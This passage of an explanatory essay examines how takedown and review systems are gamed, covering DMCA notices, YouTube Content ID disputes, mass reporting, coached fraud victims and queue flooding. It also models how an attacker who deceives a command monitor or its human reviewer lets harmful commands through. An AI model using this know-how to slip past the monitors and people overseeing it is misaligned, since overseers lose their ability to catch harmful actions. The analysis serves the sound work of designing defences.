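The default behind such removals comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law passed in 1998. It protects an online service from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the service promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a notice. The claim therefore wins at first, whether or not it is true. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and if the claimant doesn't sue within 10 business days, the service should restore the material within 14.

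For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders about copyright takedown notices. Services said that removing material was much safer than leaving it up, and one described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so even a 1% chance of losing such a case has an expected cost of up to $1,500 per work. Someone who sends a false notice owes damages only if they knowingly misrepresented the facts, and then only the amount the victim can prove.

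The law also requires more of uploaders than of claimants. Claimants swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, but uploaders must swear to the substance of their reply. A counter-notice also gives the claimant the uploader's name and address. One service told Urban and colleagues that allegedly abusive men had filed complaints about their ex-wives' photos to get the women's addresses from the counter-notices.

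### An audit of takedown requests

Urban and colleagues also checked a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that a public archive received between May and October 2013. Nearly all asked Google to remove links from its search results, and all the sampled requests appeared to be automated. In 4.2% of requests, the material was clearly not the work the claimant had named. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. In total, 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity, such as whether they identified the material properly or the law allowed the use.

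These are mostly signs of carelessness, and a questionable request can still be valid. Over two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, many of which probably did host pirated material. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* argues that a sample dominated by Google cannot represent takedown requests in general. The criticism is fair, and Google helped fund the study, though the researchers say no funder influenced or reviewed it. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many studies of wrongful removals come from people with an interest in protecting free expression, and that there is less evidence about services that fail to remove illegal material.

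The problem extends beyond Google. EFF (2020) quotes Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, as saying that about 10% of the notices it received met the formal requirements but were clearly unfounded. The default also rewards carelessness. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time. If the same rate held in the sample, Google acted on at least nine in ten of the questionable requests.

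### Who wins disputes on YouTube

On YouTube, copyright owners mostly rely on a monitor called Content ID. Approved companies supply reference files of their work, and Content ID automatically claims any upload that matches. The company can block the video, track its views or take its advertising revenue, so a false claim can earn money directly. Companies chose the revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025.

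TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to go to court to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims, but no neutral party decided them. YouTube says the claimant reviews the dispute, and the uploader wins if the claimant drops the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days. Some claimants may have dropped valid claims because pursuing them wasn't worth the trouble, and other uploaders probably never disputed invalid claims.

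Letting the claimant judge the dispute also makes it easy for a dishonest claimant to win by rejecting everything. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Many uploaders who didn't appeal presumably knew they were in the wrong, but some may have been afraid of losing their channel, because an uploader gets a strike if the claimant answers the appeal with a formal removal request and wins.

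### Mass reporting

People can also exploit this default by filing many objections. In mass reporting, a group of users, or one person with many accounts, reports the same post or account until the platform acts. YouTube says people have misused its copyright tools to censor political speech, suppress criticism of companies and bully other creators. Three strikes can end a channel, so a few successful false claims can silence a creator there.

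One person can do a lot of this. Urban and colleagues separately examined requests to Google's image search and found that a single individual had sent 53% of them, or roughly 17,000 in six months. All of that person's requests were probably invalid. About 70% of all the image requests raised serious questions, so the rate among requests from everyone else was about 36%.

A large number of reports is strong evidence only if people made them independently. Suppose one report triples the odds that a post breaks the rules. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by about 59,000, but ten reports from members of the same chat group may be worth little more than one. A platform that removes posts after a certain number of reports therefore gives organised groups a lot of power.

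Having a person review each report doesn't fully solve this. The person in the coding example wrongly flags 2% of harmless commands. If moderators had the same error rate and 50 of them separately reviewed the same harmless post, the chance that at least one removed it would be 64%. The real chance would be lower, because moderators tend to agree about the same post, but repeated reports would still make removal more likely. A platform can prevent this by letting one decision settle all reports about a post unless somebody provides new evidence.

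### When a person has the last word

If a person can overrule the monitor, an attacker can get past it by deceiving that person. In payment fraud, the fraudster doesn't need to evade the bank's monitor if the customer will tell the bank that the payment is genuine, so some fraudsters coach their victims to lie. Robin Philipp gave the Barclays cashier the kind of false answer a fraudster would want.

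Fraudsters who know what a bank will ask can make the question much less useful by coaching their victims. Suppose the bank asks what a payment is for, and the answer arouses suspicion for 80% of uncoached victims and 2% of genuine customers. An innocent-sounding answer then multiplies the odds that the payment is genuine by 4.9. If coaching reduces the 80% to 10%, the same answer raises the odds by only 9%, even if the bank's staff are as careful as before.

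Fraudsters can also wear bank staff down. If staff release a payment after the fifth angry call, fraudsters will coach their victims to call five times. Repeated calls aren't evidence of fraud either. Antonio, the New Zealand gold buyer, called his bank repeatedly about a genuine payment. The bank should reconsider only when a customer provides new evidence, however many times they call.

### Staying within the letter of a rule

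A written rule is harder to deceive or wear down than a person, but anyone who can read it can look for a way to comply without serving its purpose. Section 512 is meant to protect uploaders from false claims by restoring their material after a counter-notice unless the claimant sues. A copyright enforcement company told Urban and colleagues how uploaders in Ukraine had used this rule to protect piracy. The uploader posts a new film, then falsely claims in a counter-notice to own the worldwide rights. The film goes back up unless its real owner sues in Ukraine within ten days.

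This trick seems to have been rare. One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, and the other two followed the owner's mistakes. YouTube now screens counter-notices, and in the second half of 2023 it forwarded only 21% of them to claimants. Screening stops some pirates, but it makes the process harder for honest uploaders who don't know how to explain their legal rights.

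The rule against false notices has a similar gap. It punishes only knowing misrepresentation, so a sender who never looks at the material is safer than one who looks and has doubts. A federal appeals court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could also count as knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, reports that the US Copyright Office disagreed, arguing that the law requires actual knowledge. On that reading, a company can reduce its legal risk by sending automated notices without checking them.

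Rules can also shift abuse towards whatever they leave out, as may have happened with the international payments that Britain's reimbursement scheme doesn't cover.

### Buying time and filling the queue

If disputed actions go ahead by default, people can exploit this by finishing before anyone checks. Fraudsters usually move the money out of the receiving account before the victim complains. If disputed actions are put on hold, anyone can delay an action by disputing it, even if the dispute is certain to fail. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints. The presidential election was on 4 November, so waiting 10 to 14 business days for the videos to be restored could use up much of the time in which they mattered.

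Someone who wants to delay a decision can also overload whoever makes it. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received over five billion removal requests in 2025, or about 14 million a day. Fifteen years earlier, it received 250,000 in a whole year. Many of the links were not in Google's index. The senders may only want pirated copies removed, but their requests affect reviewers the same way a deliberate attempt to overwhelm them would. Urban and colleagues found that services receiving huge numbers of automated notices no longer had people review most of them. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak that with "notice sending robots talking to notice receiving robots", often nobody looks at the material.

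### The coding example under attack

The table below uses the coding example to show how much damage each kind of attack does. It changes one error rate at a time and still assumes that the errors are independent. In the second column, an attacker has deceived the monitor, which catches only 30% of harmful commands. In the third, an attacker has deceived the person, who catches only 10%. In the last column, an attacker has caused the monitor to flag 30% of harmless commands instead of 5%.

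| Rule | Misses, original | Misses, monitor deceived | Misses, person deceived | False alarms, original | False alarms, monitor over-flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor decides | 10 | 70 | 10 | 495 | 2,970 |
| Person decides | 30 | 30 | 90 | 198 | 198 |
| Either-objects | 3 | 21 | 9 | 683 | 3,109 |
| Both-must-object | 37 | 79 | 91 | 10 | 59 |
| Third reviewer breaks ties | 13 | 38 | 34 | 23 | 120 |

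The either-objects rule withstands deception best, because anyone who wants a harmful action to go through has to deceive both the monitor and the person. If both are deceived, misses rise to 63. But the rule makes obstruction easy, because corrupting one signal is enough to block other people's harmless actions. A monitor that flags too much has little effect under the both-must-object rule, but deceiving either checker lets most of the harm through.

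The better default depends on what an attacker wants. A fraudster wants a payment to go through, which favours letting either signal stop it. Someone making a false copyright claim wants another person's video taken down, which favours requiring a second signal before removing it. A bank and a video platform could reasonably choose opposite defaults even if their monitors were equally accurate.

The third reviewer does fairly well in every column, but only by doing far more work. When the monitor over-flags, disputes rise from 707 to about 3,080. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 154 hours instead of 35. If the reviewer still has time for only 707, chosen at random, the results depend more on what happens to the rest than on how good the reviewer is. Releasing the rest would result in about 32 misses and 73 false alarms, while blocking them would result in about 5 misses and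 2,420 false alarms. The third reviewer can also be deceived by the same lie as the first person. If both catch only 10% of harmful commands, misses rise from 34 to 83.

False alarms can also make misses more likely later. Originally, the monitor's lone objection was worth acting on if a miss was more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. When the monitor over-flags, that threshold rises to about 108. An organisation that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would now be right to ignore those objections, including the 27 that are correct.

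### Penalties for false claims

The obvious defence is to punish people who make false claims. Let *g* be what a false claim earns, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* the penalty. A false claim is profitable if *g* is greater than *qF*, so *F* has to exceed *g*/*q* to deter it. If a claim earns $50 and one false claimant in 100 is punished, the penalty must be above $5,000.

But a large penalty can also deter honest claimants, who might worry that a court would wrongly punish them. If an honest claim is worth *v* and the chance of wrongful punishment is *w*, honest people will stop making claims when the penalty exceeds *v*/*w*. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

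*g*/*q* < *F* < *v*/*w*

If an honest claim is worth $200 and courts wrongly punish one honest claimant in 10,000, any penalty between $5,000 and $2 million will work. If they wrongly punish one in 20, honest people will stop making claims once the penalty reaches $4,000, which is below the $5,000 minimum, so no penalty works.

The Copyright Office objected that easier penalties could deter even people who send notices in good faith, which is essentially a concern about *w*. Urban and colleagues instead recommend punishing reckless claims as well as knowingly false ones, and letting victims recover a fixed sum without proving their losses. They point out that notices to Google Search from individuals rose more than sevenfold between 2009 and 2012, which gives little sign that legal warnings on submission forms deterred people. That is weak evidence about penalties, because courts rarely enforced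 them. Still, a recklessness standard seems better for automated claims, since senders would no longer benefit from not checking them. An honest company can protect itself by checking a sample of its claims.

No penalty will deter somebody a court cannot identify or reach. YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators, who use fake names, and the Ukrainian uploaders had little to fear from an American court. Closing an account is easier than suing its owner, and YouTube closes tens of thousands a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools. Losing an account is serious for a company that earns money through Content ID, but not for somebody who can open another in five minutes.

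### Random audits

Random audits are good at catching people who make many false claims. If a platform checks 1% of claims, someone who files 500 false ones has a 99.3% chance of having at least one checked, while someone who files only one has a 1% chance. Audits would therefore do much more to deter a company that carelessly files many false claims than a man who files one to get his ex-wife's address.

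Checking 1% of the requests Google receives would mean reading about 140,000 a day. Checking a fixed number from each large sender would be more practical. If 1% of a sender's requests are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false request, whether the sender filed ten thousand or a billion. If the sample includes one, the platform could hold that sender's later requests for review until the sender fixes the problem. Random selection also prevents people from learning which claims will escape a check, as they could if the platform checked only claims above a certain size.

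### Evidence an attacker doesn't control

A second opinion adds little if it relies on evidence from the same person as the first. A coached customer can tell the same story to the cashier, the fraud team and a manager. The receiving bank may know that the receiving account is a week old, which coaching the customer can't change. A bank can also phone the supposed seller, as long as it doesn't get the number from the customer.

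For copyright claims, the equivalent is to ask the claimant for proof before removing anything. YouTube says it isn't in a position to decide who owns a work, which is reasonable when two companies disagree about a contract but less convincing for a 19th-century folk song. Media Nov gave up when a journalist asked about its claim, so it might also have given up if YouTube had asked for evidence.

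Asking everyone for proof would slow down honest claimants, including those trying to remove a newly leaked film. A platform could ask for proof first only when delay does little harm or the claim looks unusual, such as a claim on a video that has been up for five years. It could remove a leaked film immediately and ask for the evidence afterwards.

### Separate limits for each claimant

Limiting what each claimant can do prevents any one of them from using up the others' share of the reviewers' time. YouTube similarly gives its most powerful tools only to approved users. Anyone can request a removal through its public form, but only 7,626 copyright owners had access to Content ID in 2025. YouTube judged over 6% of requests through the form to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Vetting probably explains only part of the difference,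 because companies that need Content ID also have more to lose from making false claims.

Vetting can fail when an approved company acts for other people. Someone claimed the folk singer Murphy Campbell's videos through the Content ID access of Vydia, a music distributor, which later released the claims and banned the user (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). A bad claim in Content ID can also spread much further than one made through the form. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover as a reference file and inadvertently made claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own. Limits should therefore apply to the person behind each claim, and to how many videos a new reference file can affect before somebody checks it.

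A single limit for everyone would be unfair to large copyright owners, who file many claims because people often copy their work. A better limit would rise as a claimant's record in random audits improves. Claims above the limit could still go into a separate queue, where a flood would mostly delay the claimant who sent it. To get around this, an attacker would need many accounts with good records, which is much harder than sending more claims from one account.
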